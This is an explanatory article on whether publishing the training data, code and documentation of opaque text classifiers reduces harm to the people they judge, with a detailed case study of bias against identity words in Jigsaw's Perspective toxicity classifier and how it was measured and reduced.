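# Opaque text classifiers and the people they judge: does publishing training data and code reduce harm?

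## What an opaque text classifier is and what can be disclosed about it

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label or score to a piece of text, such as "toxic" or "written by AI". Social networks and news sites use classifiers to find abusive posts, universities use them to look for machine-written essays, and employers use them to rank job applications. The affected user is the person whose text the program scores and who bears the consequences. That person is rarely the customer. The newspaper, university or employer chooses the classifier and decides what happens after a bad score.

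A classifier is opaque when affected users cannot see its data, code or reasons, or cannot understand them. Researchers and lawmakers have mostly turned to two remedies, disclosure and explanation. Disclosure means making a system's data, code, documentation or test results available to people outside the developer. Explanation means giving the reasons a particular text received its score. Whether either helps affected users depends on how the classifier is built and which parts of it outsiders could use.

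### From a comment to a score

In an invented example, a local newspaper lets readers comment on its articles but forbids threats and insults, which it calls "toxic". A reader comments under a report on parking charges, "This plan will kill the high street."

The developer of the newspaper's classifier started with old comments, say 100,000 of them. It wrote instructions on what counts as toxic and paid people, called annotators, to label each comment. The labelled comments are the training data. During training, a program runs through these examples and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, until the model's outputs are close to the annotators' labels. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Spotify, notes that annotators disagree with one another and that relabelling the old examples when the guidelines change is often impractical.

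The finished model gives any new comment a score between 0 and 1. The reader's comment gets 0.83, perhaps because "kill" appeared mostly in threats among the old comments. The newspaper has set a threshold of 0.80, the score above which it treats a comment as toxic, and its site hides everything over that line. So the comment disappears, although it threatens and insults nobody. It is a false positive: a text that the classifier flags although it does not have the property in question. A threshold of 0.90 would have spared it, and would also have let through any real threat that scored 0.85. (All this takes for granted that the score measures toxicity in the first place, a separate problem known as construct validity.)

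The share of hidden comments that are mistakes depends on how common toxic comments are, as well as on the quality of the classifier. Suppose readers post 10,000 comments in a week and 200 of them are toxic, a base rate of 2%. If the classifier catches 90% of the toxic comments and wrongly flags 3% of the harmless ones, it hides 180 toxic comments and 294 harmless ones, so 62% of what the newspaper hides broke no rule. A reader who complains that most hidden comments were harmless may therefore be right even if the developer accurately advertises a 3% false positive rate. On a site with a base rate of 20%, the same classifier would hide 1,800 toxic comments and 240 harmless ones, and only 12% of the hidden comments would be mistakes. In general, with base rate *b*, detection rate *t* and false positive rate *f*, the mistaken share of flagged texts is *f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *tb*].

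### Language models that read a written policy

Since about 2023, general language models like those behind chatbots have taken over a growing share of this work. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes an early version. Policy experts write a rule and label a small set of examples by hand, and GPT-4 labels the same examples from the rule alone. Where the labels differ, the experts look at GPT-4's reasoning, clarify the rule and try again. In October 2025 OpenAI released a model for this purpose that anyone can download, which takes a policy and a text and returns a label with its reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that an older classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer it from labelled examples.

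Meta said in June 2026 that AI did half of its content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the new systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts they should leave up. Meta replied that in tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Outsiders can't tell from these figures how many harmless posts come down, because Meta did not say in its reply how many mistakes the humans made.

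*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that takes a single string *q*, made up of an instruction, the policy and the content, and returns *P*(*y* = 1 | *q*), the probability that the content violates the policy. With such a model, the newspaper would still get a score and could still set a threshold. But the paper's sample prompt also has slots for the user's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts, so the model may be judging a good deal about the author as well as the text.

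The larger change is in who holds the material that determines the classifier's decisions. In the newspaper's old classifier, the rule was implicit in 100,000 labelled comments. With a language model, the newspaper may hold only a page of policy and a few hundred test examples. The training data is now the large body of text that another company used to build the model, plus any labelled judgments that company used for further training. OpenAI, for example, trained its internal moderation model by rewarding it for matching the judgments of human experts. The only part of the code that the newspaper still controls is a prompt, and the weights usually belong to someone else.

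The newspaper could publish its prompt, but readers still might not be able to tell from it how the model would classify a particular text. Palla and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, sort playlist requests from a music platform under policies that differed in style but hardly in meaning. A version with altered punctuation and a more concise version reached almost the same accuracy, 78.90% and 78.97%, yet the model gave different answers on some of the same requests. They add that when such a system makes a mistake, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the policy's wording or the model's interpretation of it. *Case as Judge* (2026) still treats sensitivity to small changes of wording as an obstacle to consistent moderation. It proposes returning to examples, which outsiders could at least read if they were published. The system looks up stored precedents that resemble a new post,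 and each one that is similar enough counts as a vote. Changing the policy means relabelling precedents.

Older classifiers are also still in use. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform its policy-reading model, which is also slow and expensive to run. The company therefore uses small classifiers to select texts for a closer look. It has also suggested training a smaller model on GPT-4's labels, in which case no human annotator would have seen most of the examples.

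### Three kinds of opacity

A text classifier can be opaque for several reasons, and publishing its training data and code addresses only some of them. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three. A company may keep its system secret to protect its business or to stop people from gaming it. People may lack the expertise to read code or interpret a model, even when these are public. And a model may be so complex that even experts with full access cannot follow how it reaches a result.

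The newspaper's reader could face all of these kinds of opacity. If the developer published everything, the secrecy would be gone, but most readers would still need a programmer's help. The programmer could run the comment through the model and get 0.83 again, but could not briefly explain how millions of weights produced that number. Language models make this last kind of opacity worse because they have far more weights than older classifiers and do many things besides moderation.

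### What an organisation can disclose

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between releasing a component of a generative AI system and making it accessible, which means that people have the money, skills and equipment to use it. The distinction also applies to classifiers.

| What an organisation can disclose | What it contains | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
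| Documentation | Intended uses, known weaknesses, origin of the data | Journalists, regulators and buyers; affected users if the language is plain |
| Code | The programs that train and run the model | Programmers, provided they also get the software libraries it needs |
| Weights | The trained model itself | Engineers with suitable hardware, who can score any text they like |
| Labelled training data | The example texts and their labels | Researchers who can search and count; lay readers for single examples |
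| Annotation instructions or policy prompt | The rule that annotators or the model received | Affected users, who can hold their own text against it |
| Annotator information | Who labelled the texts, and how often they disagreed | Researchers who suspect that annotators misread a group's language |
| Test results | Error rates, at best for each group and at a stated threshold | Regulators, buyers and journalists |
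| Reasons for one decision | What counted for or against a particular text | The affected user and whoever hears the appeal |

Costs vary widely between the rows. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that running Llama 3.1 405B, one of the strongest models then available for download, took at least eight specialised processors, or about $200,000 before the cost of servers. They call the Pile, a training corpus of 1,346 gigabytes, relatively accessible to host. Many older text classifiers are small enough to run on a laptop. A policy is free to read, and OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced policies, written as prompts, that any parent could look through.

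A developer can disclose everything it has about a classifier without revealing how an organisation uses the scores, because the organisation usually chooses the threshold and what happens above it. The newspaper set the threshold at 0.80 and decided to hide comments that scored above it. Someone who downloaded the weights could reproduce the score of 0.83 and still not know whether it was high enough for the site to hide the comment.

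### The harms at stake

Hiding a remark about parking does little harm, but algorithmic systems can cause other harms. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) reviews 172 papers and frameworks to identify them. It calls the harms sociotechnical because they arise from a system together with the institution and social setting in which people use it, and it sorts them into five types.

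Representational harm reinforces the low standing of a social group, as when a toxicity classifier tends to mark mere mentions of disabilities as toxic. Allocative harm withholds work, money or other resources, as when a program ranks men's résumés above those of other applicants. Quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works worse for some groups than for others. For instance, creators from marginalised communities describe feeling alienated when moderation software hides topics that matter to them. Interpersonal harm damages relations between people or takes away their sense of control. For example, some creators tone down their posts for fear of shadow banning, in which a platform quietly shows a person's posts to fewer people. Societal harm, such as censorship, builds up over many decisions.

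The same error can cause several kinds of harm. If a video creator uses "kill" in a title, a classifier that penalises words with more than one meaning might cost them advertising income, which is an allocative harm.

These differences affect the choice of remedy. A job applicant can ask why a program ranked one résumé low, but showing that the program favours men requires comparing many résumés. When a creator drops a sentence before posting, there is no decision about that sentence to explain.

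### Disclosing a system and explaining a decision

European courts have had to decide how far disclosure differs from explanation. The leading case concerns credit scoring, not text, but its reasoning applies to automated decisions generally. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract worth €10 a month because the firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her insufficiently creditworthy in an automated assessment. CK demanded the "meaningful information about the logic involved" to which people are entitled in such cases under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law. The firm claimed trade secrecy. A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who concluded that CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value the firm had assigned to her on each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and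 after her own, so that she could check the result.

By contrast, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, that CK had a right to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles that the firm had applied to her data. It also held that neither "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. The judges suggested that the Vienna court might find it enough for the firm to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. A firm that invokes trade secrets must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically rule out access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

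The right covers fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. The regulation gives automated recruiting as an example, so a rejected job applicant has a fair claim to it, though the newspaper's reader probably does not.

Suppose the newspaper told the reader anyway that the comment would have scored 0.20 without the word "kill". The reader would know what to rephrase or dispute, but not how many other harmless comments had been rejected because of the same word. A researcher with the labelled data and the model could find that out, but would not know that this reader's comment had been rejected.

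Even a simple explanation is hard to get right. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed several computer-generated explanations of automated credit decisions to legal experts who work on AI. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and short of information. The study was small, with nine usable questionnaires and six interviews.

An explanation can also be clear but false. Dun & Bradstreet gave CK information suggesting that her credit standing was very good, but the assessment that led a phone company to turn her down had rated her as unable to pay €10 a month. CK had reason to doubt the explanation because she already knew that the company had refused her. If the error had been less obvious, only someone with the formula and the data would have noticed it.

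## Why publishing code and training data is expected to reduce harm

Catching Dun & Bradstreet's false explanation would not, by itself, have got CK her phone contract. Before publication can help a person whom a classifier has judged, five things have to happen in turn:

1. The developer publishes the material in which the fault shows.
2. Someone competent examines it.
3. That person finds the fault.
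4. Someone with the power to change the classifier, or the way an organisation uses it, acts on the finding.
5. Affected users fare better as a result.

If any step in this chain fails, affected users are no better off. If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of happening once the previous one had happened, the whole chain would have about a 33% chance (0.8⁵). The 80% figure is invented, but disclosure can fail more often than it succeeds even when each step is likely.

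More readers improve the odds of finding a fault. If twenty people work independently and each has a 10% chance of spotting it, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Programmers call this idea Linus's Law: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, see this idea behind much of modern computer security, including the rewards that companies pay for reports of flaws and the public contests in which the American standards agency NIST vets encryption methods. They also cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's caveat that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix it promptly. Extra readers do little to ensure prompt fixes, because only the newspaper can change the threshold of its comment filter, however many people find the fault.

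Groups that publish open models, such as EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI, extend the reasoning from code to weights and training data. Publishing the training data matters a good deal for a classifier, because its labels can be wrong even when the training code is correct.

### Documents to accompany the data

Few people could read 100,000 labelled comments, so researchers have proposed short documents to go with them. In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, Bender and Friedman (2018) asked anyone who publishes a collection of texts to explain why they chose those texts, which language variety they contain, who wrote them and in what situation, and who annotated them. They proposed publishing the full statement with the data and including a summary of 60 to 100 words in every later paper that uses it. Someone deploying a classifier could then check whether the people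 who wrote and labelled its training data resemble the people it will judge.

One of their worked examples is a statement describing labels for about 19,000 tweets that researchers had collected to study hate speech detection. A reader learns from it that the curators searched for contentious terms, that about 23% of the tweets were reactions to one Australian television show, *My Kitchen Rules*, and that Islam was the main subject of the racist tweets. The only information it gives about the 1,065 crowdworkers who labelled tweets is the regions most of them came from. A newspaper considering a classifier trained on these tweets to moderate comments about parking would have reason to hesitate even before testing it.

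Bender and Friedman also describe a real program that rated how positive reviews were and scored Mexican restaurants below others with similar star ratings. The program had learned its word associations from general web text, in which "Mexican" tended to appear near negative words. Knowing this about the data was key to diagnosing the fault.

The argument for the rest of the chain relies on an invented story. A hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, adopts an American system that looks for disease outbreaks in local tweets. One component was trained on edited British and American English, so it discards most of the tweets as "not English", and doctors end up ordering needless tests. A data statement describing that component's training data would have let the hospital's staff see the mismatch and ask for a replacement before launch. But the hospital suffers from the errors itself, which gives it a strong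 reason to act. A newspaper that hides a harmless comment loses almost nothing and may never hear about the mistake.

Gebru and colleagues based the format in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) on the sheets that come with electronic components. A datasheet lists questions about how and why people made a dataset and who maintains it. Some questions are ethical, such as whether there are tasks nobody should use the data for. In 2019, Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which apply the idea to the finished model. *MetaGAI* (2026), a paper on generating such documents automatically, lists their contents as intended use, evaluation settings, performance and limitations.

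By 2021, language models were being trained on far more text than anyone could describe at this level of detail. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, written that year by Bender, Gebru and two colleagues, argued that developers should budget for documentation and collect no more text than they can document.

### What developers write down

Model cards came into wide use. Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, encourages them, and *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed the 32,111 cards on the site in October 2022. Under half of the models had a card, but those that did accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Developers had filled in a section on training in 74.3% of the cards, on limitations in 17.4% and on evaluation in 15.4%. Only about a quarter of the evaluation sections, or roughly 4% of all cards, gave results. These tended to be averages over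 a whole test set, which can hide a classifier's failure on one group's language.

More recent counts vary with the models studied and the method used. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found information about bias and fairness in about 60% of them, though it was often superficial. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) generated machine-readable inventories of models on the site. Of these inventories, 16.74% included technical limitations and 9.76% included an assessment of safety risks. The figure for technical limitations is close to the one from 2022, but documentation may still have improved, because the software can leave a field empty when it misses information.

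The length of a model card is a poor guide to its quality. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined 18 popular cards, which averaged 1,129 words, and found that its automatic measures could not distinguish a card that explains the model's limitations from one that is merely long. Cards also often lack information about people. *ES-Trace* (2026) checked the cards of code-writing models for 20 aspects of ethical sourcing and found that developers largely neglected six, mostly social and labour-related ones. If the cards of toxicity classifiers have the same gap, an outsider who suspects that the annotators misunderstood a group's language will not find the information needed to start investigating.

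A model card's effect on the people the model judges is harder to measure. Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards, at about 40 minutes each, for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. They compared downloads over the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models, and found that downloads of the newly documented models rose moderately. For a toxicity classifier, such a rise could mean that users were choosing better models or that a faulty one was hiding comments on more sites, and download counts can't show which.

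### Whether engineers notice problems

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether a datasheet changes what engineers notice. She gave 23 machine-learning engineers an assignment with ethical problems built in. In the assignment, a chain of jewellery shops wanted to use face recognition to identify repeat offenders and eventually predict suspicious behaviour, and the sample photographs showed mostly white men. Eleven engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet that mentioned this imbalance. All the engineers worked for about 25 minutes, thinking aloud.

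Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet raised an ethical issue unprompted, compared with four of the 12 without one. If datasheets made no difference, a gap at least this large in their favour would occur by chance about 15% of the time, so the result is promising but weak. The sessions themselves add some support, because four of the seven were reading the datasheet when they first raised an issue, and some reacted to plain technical facts, such as how the curators had selected the photographs. Bender and Friedman had predicted that a description of the data could prompt ethical questions even if it contained none.

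Engineers who noticed a problem did not always agree about it. One who had a datasheet preferred a system that erred towards false positives, because he or she thought missing a thief would be worse. Another, who had no datasheet, asked whether a $500 ring was worth the danger to a customer if the shop called the police over a false match. Two considered darkening the skin in existing photographs to balance the dataset. Once Boyd began asking questions, 22 of the 23 engineers named at least one ethical issue, which suggests that a colleague who asks questions might achieve much of what a datasheet does.

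The experiment used photographs of faces, so it may overstate how useful datasheets are for text. Anyone scrolling through the photographs could see that most showed white men, but a person skimming 100,000 comments would not notice that annotators had mistaken jokes for threats in a few thousand of them.

Writing the documentation is also supposed to make developers reflect on their own data, so they might find faults before outsiders do. But in a 2022 interview study, *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, fourteen practitioners at a large technology company answered questions from the datasheet template and did not connect them with the responsible use of AI. They wanted to automate as much of the work as possible. Automation would produce more complete documents, but a developer who never has to answer the questions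 has less reason to think about them.

### Objections to relying on disclosure

In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Ananny and Crawford challenge the assumption that people who can see a system will know how it works and be able to govern it. They set out ten limitations of transparency as an ideal and question whether opening a "black box" would ever be sufficient. The programmer who rescored the parking comment, for example, could explain little despite having seen everything. *Transparent to whom* (2018) adds that holding an algorithm accountable requires a critical audience, meaning people able and willing to question it.

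Hall and colleagues reply that people don't need technical knowledge to benefit from openness. Hardly anyone who types a card number into a website understands encryption, but people still benefit from its openness because specialists have examined the methods and institutions insist on good ones. By analogy, the newspaper's reader doesn't need to understand the classifier if a competent auditor does.

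Governing is harder because auditors need someone to listen to their findings. Security researchers spent decades building procedures for reporting flaws, and companies often threatened them with legal action while they did so. Many prominent AI tools still have terms of service that forbid or discourage research that would uncover faults. In *Making Transparency Advocates*, Bell and Stoyanovich (2025) blame misaligned incentives inside companies, where staff answer first for launches and user engagement. They gave a workshop on transparency to 27 professionals, four of whom reported pressing for it at work in the following days. One of Boyd's engineers described the difficulty for employees: "It's important to be able to raise your voice without losing your job."

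Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, accept that publication needs support of this kind. They expect transparency to advance accountability as part of a "trust but verify" approach, which also includes whistleblower protection, legal safe harbours for outside evaluators and a system for reporting harm after release. They write about the most capable general models, but a newspaper's comment filter would need similar measures. Without reports from affected users, for instance, nobody would know whether a repair had worked.

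Another objection is that developers who publish a weakness may feel excused from fixing it. In the 100 most popular model cards of 2022, Liang and colleagues found disclaimers in 89.2% of the limitations sections that developers had filled in, against 11.6% across all cards. A note that a classifier is "not intended for production" shifts responsibility to whoever deploys it. Requiring disclosure can also backfire. Bender and Friedman imagined a future in which conferences made data statements compulsory and researchers reused old datasets because they could copy the statements.

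A published warning can also serve as evidence. If a newspaper deploys a classifier against its developer's written advice, an affected user can quote that advice. Companies that adopt responsible practices often do so under outside pressure, according to Bell and Stoyanovich, and a published document makes pressure easier to apply. Bender and Friedman made a similarly limited claim for data statements, which they called "critical enabling infrastructure" and not a solution to bias. None of these studies compares developers who disclosed a weakness with developers who did not, so it is unknown how often developers publish a disclaimer instead of fixing the problem. A developer can also disclose everything in good faith and still have a score that measures the wrong thing.

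Disclosure can also harm the people in the data. The people who wrote the 19,000 tweets never agreed to appear in a hate-speech collection, and anyone who has a tweet's wording can search for its author. Removing names is weak protection. AOL and Netflix both released supposedly anonymous records of their users in the 2000s, and outsiders identified some of them. Annotators are exposed too, because the data statement for the tweets gives the gender, ethnicity, native language and income class of 16 expert annotators, and some categories contain only one person.

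Bender and Friedman suggest asking for permission and giving ranges instead of exact values. That may be enough to protect annotators, but Hall and colleagues regard the confidentiality of training data as an open problem, because a model can leak some of its training data even if that data is never released. The privacy objection is therefore strongest against publishing the texts themselves and much weaker against publishing annotation instructions or error rates, which don't describe individuals.

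Burrell listed the risk of evasion among companies' reasons for secrecy. The standard answer from computer security goes back to 1883, when the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy obtained its design. Hall and colleagues concede that hiding a system can make it harder to attack, but they warn against relying on secrecy because the flaws remain and an attacker may find them first.

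The argument from cryptography applies only in part to classifiers. A cipher with a public design still has a secret key, but a classifier relies only on the textual features it has learned to associate with toxicity or machine authorship. People who know those features can change them without changing the text's meaning. Hall and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, and say they know of no good parallel in security for a system that becomes less useful because people know how it works.

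How far the risk of evasion justifies secrecy depends on what would be published. Anyone with a model's weights can privately test as many messages as they like, so a developer might reasonably restrict the weights to vetted researchers, much as security researchers often report a flaw privately before publishing it. Error rates are of little use to someone trying to evade the classifier. Secrecy also disadvantages people who rarely comment more than people who post abuse every day, because the daily posters can learn from experience what gets through.

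## Jigsaw's comment classifier and identity words

Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse, published much of the data and code behind its comment classifier. Outsiders found a serious fault in the classifier by typing in sentences, without using the data or the code. Jigsaw's researchers then traced the fault to the training data.

Jigsaw's classifier grew out of a project with the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. For *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) had crowdworkers label over 100,000 Wikipedia comments and trained a classifier that recognised personal attacks about as well as three crowdworkers combined. Jigsaw also published about 160,000 comments that 5,000 crowdworkers had rated for toxicity, taken from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. In 2017 it launched Perspective, a service that returns a toxicity score for any text a website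 sends it. Its users included the New York Times and the Guardian.

### Harmless sentences with high scores

In August 2017, *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google*, a post on ConceptNet's language-technology blog, reported the toxicity scores that Perspective, Jigsaw's comment classifier, gave to pairs of similar sentences. "Christianity is a major world religion" scored 37%, and "Islam is a major world religion" scored 66%. "Hello, my name is Emily" scored 4%, and "Hello, my name is Shaniqua" scored 21%.

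Around the same time, the magazine Wired used Perspective to map toxic commenters across the United States, and Vermont ranked worst. Jessamyn West, a librarian in Vermont, began typing descriptions of people into Perspective to find out why. Sentences in which the speaker was black or gay got high toxicity scores. According to Engadget's *Google’s comment-ranking system will be a hit with the alt-right* (2017), "I am a gay black woman" scored 87%, while "I am a man" was among the least toxic. Engadget's reporter also tried "People will die if they kill Obamacare", which scored 95%. A newspaper with a threshold of 80% would have hidden both that sentence and "I am a gay black woman".

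Jigsaw had checked for errors but missed this one. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a page for developers, says that the model did well on test data and that the team had also checked the annotators' labels. After users reported the problem, the team went through the training data again and found that the labels were correct. Comments that named certain groups were often toxic, so the model had learned to treat the name as a sign of toxicity.

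### How a neutral word became evidence of toxicity

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, worked at Jigsaw and counted identity words in 127,820 of the Wikipedia comments. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In a separate sample from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If that base rate also holds for the training data, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a comment containing "gay" is toxic:

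*P*(toxic | "gay") = *P*("gay" | toxic) × *P*(toxic) / *P*("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

So the word "gay" raises the chance that a comment is toxic from 9.6% to 58%. About 640 comments contained it, of which about 370 were toxic and 270 harmless. Although the word itself is not an insult, a program that labelled every comment containing it as toxic would be right more often than wrong.

A real classifier also takes the other words into account, and in a long comment they may outweigh "gay", but "I am a gay man" contains hardly anything that could. The model was capable of learning from context, but its training data had only about 270 harmless comments containing "gay", so ignoring context barely raised its training error. The ordinary test set came from the same source and also had few such comments, perhaps 70 out of 31,866. Getting all of them wrong would have added only 0.2 percentage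 points to the model's error rate.

The same calculation gives rough figures for other words in the paper:

| Word | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Chance that a comment with the word is toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 10% |
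| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% |

"Gay" is the only word in these figures with a toxic share above 50%, so they don't support the simpler account on Google's page, which says that most comments with words for race, religion and gender were toxic. The overall frequency of "black" also doesn't explain why sentences about black people scored high. Comment length may be part of the explanation, because toxic comments tended to be short and the imbalance was larger among short comments.

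### Adding harmless examples

Dixon and colleagues added harmless texts containing the affected words. Relabelling the data would not have helped, because the labels were correct. They took the new texts from Wikipedia articles, assuming that published articles are not toxic. A check of 1,000 texts confirmed this for 99.5% of them. By the calculation above, "gay" alone needed about 3,200 more harmless examples to bring its toxic share down from 58% to the base rate. In all, they added 4,620 texts, equal to less than 4% of the original training data.

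They also matched the additions by length, adding enough harmless text for each word and each range of lengths to bring the toxic share down to that of the whole dataset. Long passages about gay history would probably have taught the model little about five-word comments.

To test the result, they wrote template sentences and filled them with about 50 identity words. "I am a [word] person, ask me anything" is harmless whichever word goes in, and "I hate all [word]" is toxic. This gave 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. For each word *t*, the researchers compared the false positive rate on sentences with that word, FPR*ₜ*, with the rate on all the template sentences, and added up the gaps:

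False positive equality difference = Σ*ₜ* |FPR − FPR*ₜ*|

The sum is zero if the classifier wrongly flags harmless sentences at the same rate for every word. A second sum does the same for toxic sentences that the classifier misses. Dixon and colleagues trained each version of the model ten times, and included a control version with 4,620 random texts from Wikipedia articles.

| Measure | Original model | Random texts added | Texts with identity words added |
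|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the false positive gaps | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Sum of the gaps for missed toxic sentences | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |
| Ability to rank ordinary comments (1 = perfect) | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |

The false positive gaps shrank by 29% with almost no loss of general accuracy. They did not shrink in the control version, so the improvement came from the identity words and not simply from adding data. The sums apparently cover all ten training runs, since the gaps for about 50 words could not otherwise add up to more than 50. On that reading, the average gap for a word fell from about 15 percentage points to between 10 and 11, which is still large.

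Dixon and colleagues also point out that the harm depends on how a site uses the scores. A site that hides high-scoring comments makes it harder to discuss being gay. If its moderators instead read high-scoring comments first, the site might publish comments about being gay sooner than other comments, to the disadvantage of everyone else.

### A measure that could hide the bias

The sums depend on the threshold, and many sites use the scores without a threshold. Dixon and colleagues therefore proposed another measure, pinned AUC. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. The tester calculates the pinned AUC for "gay" by mixing equal numbers of comments containing that word and comments from the whole dataset, then computing the AUC of the mixture. The pinned AUC falls if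 harmless comments containing "gay" score higher than toxic comments on other subjects.

Much the same team later reported a flaw in pinned AUC in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019). They deleted half of the harmless "gay" sentences from the template test and measured the same model again. Its pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91, so it looked less biased although nobody had changed it. Pinned AUC averages over every pair of a toxic and a harmless comment. The bias shows mainly in pairs that match a harmless "gay" comment with a toxic comment from the general sample, and deleting harmless "gay" comments leaves fewer such pairs. Those comments are already scarce in real data, and that scarcity caused the bias, so the measure would tend to understate the bias for the words it affected most.

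Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, proposed five measures instead. One is how often a toxic sentence from the rest of the test outscores a harmless one containing a given identity word. Perspective's first version scored 0.43 on this measure for "homosexual", so a harmless template sentence with the word usually outscored a toxic one. The sixth version, which Jigsaw had trained with extra harmless text, scored 0.91. For "gay", the score rose from 0.57 to 0.84.

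Retraining barely changed another of the five measures, which compares harmless sentences with one another. A harmless sentence with "gay" scored higher than a random harmless sentence 98% of the time in the first version and 97% in the sixth. A site that hid comments above a well-chosen threshold would have made fewer mistakes with the new version, but one that sorted comments by score would still have placed harmless comments with "gay" above nearly all other harmless ones.

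### The Civil Comments data and the 2019 competition

Template sentences are much simpler than what people write. For a more realistic test, Borkan and colleagues released 1.8 million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that had shut down in 2017. Crowdworkers had labelled all the comments for toxicity and 450,000 of them also for the groups they mentioned, so the group labels cover phrases that a word list would miss, such as "people who do not believe in any god". Toxic comments made up 8% of the whole set but 28% of the comments that mentioned homosexuality, so the imbalance was evidently not limited to Wikipedia.

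On real comments of under 100 characters, Perspective's sixth version did better than the first for most groups. Its performance across comments of all lengths changed much less, perhaps because Jigsaw had added mostly short comments to the training data. The added text helped where Jigsaw had noticed and corrected an imbalance, but scores did not improve for short comments about black and Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no harmless text.

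In 2019 Jigsaw used the Civil Comments data for a public competition on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, to build toxicity classifiers with less of this bias. In *Your fairness may vary*, Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) trained more than a dozen language models on the same data and on a second dataset. Models of similar accuracy differed widely in how evenly they treated comments that mentioned religion, race or gender, and model size explained little of the difference. The researchers could also reduce the unevenness without retraining, by adjusting a model's scores. In one case this halved the gap in error rates and lowered accuracy by about 2%.

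### What later tests found

By December 2020, Perspective usually did not flag a sentence just for naming a group. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) interviewed 21 people from organisations that deal with online hate and wrote 3,728 short test sentences covering 29 things a hate speech classifier should be able to do. Perspective correctly classified 84% of neutral statements that named a group, 54% of positive ones such as "I love immigrants", and 16% of sentences that quoted hate to condemn it. It wrongly flagged 96% of sentences like "No Muslim deserves to die". These errors were spread about equally across all seven groups in the test. Röttger and colleagues used Perspective's score for attacks on identity, with a threshold of 0.5, so their results are not directly comparable with the toxicity scores of 2017.

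Smaller differences also remained in the toxicity score. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"* reports a score of 32% for "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" and 3% for the same sentence with "French man" in place of "Black woman". Neither score would reach a threshold of 0.80.

Errors on harmless uses of insulting words are harder to correct. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (*Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, 2021) ran tweets by American drag queens through Perspective, which rated many of the drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. The researchers attribute this to "mock impoliteness", the friendly insults that some LGBTQ people use to cope with hostility. Jigsaw's remedy of adding Wikipedia text to the training data could hardly have helped, since Wikipedia articles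 contain few friendly insults.

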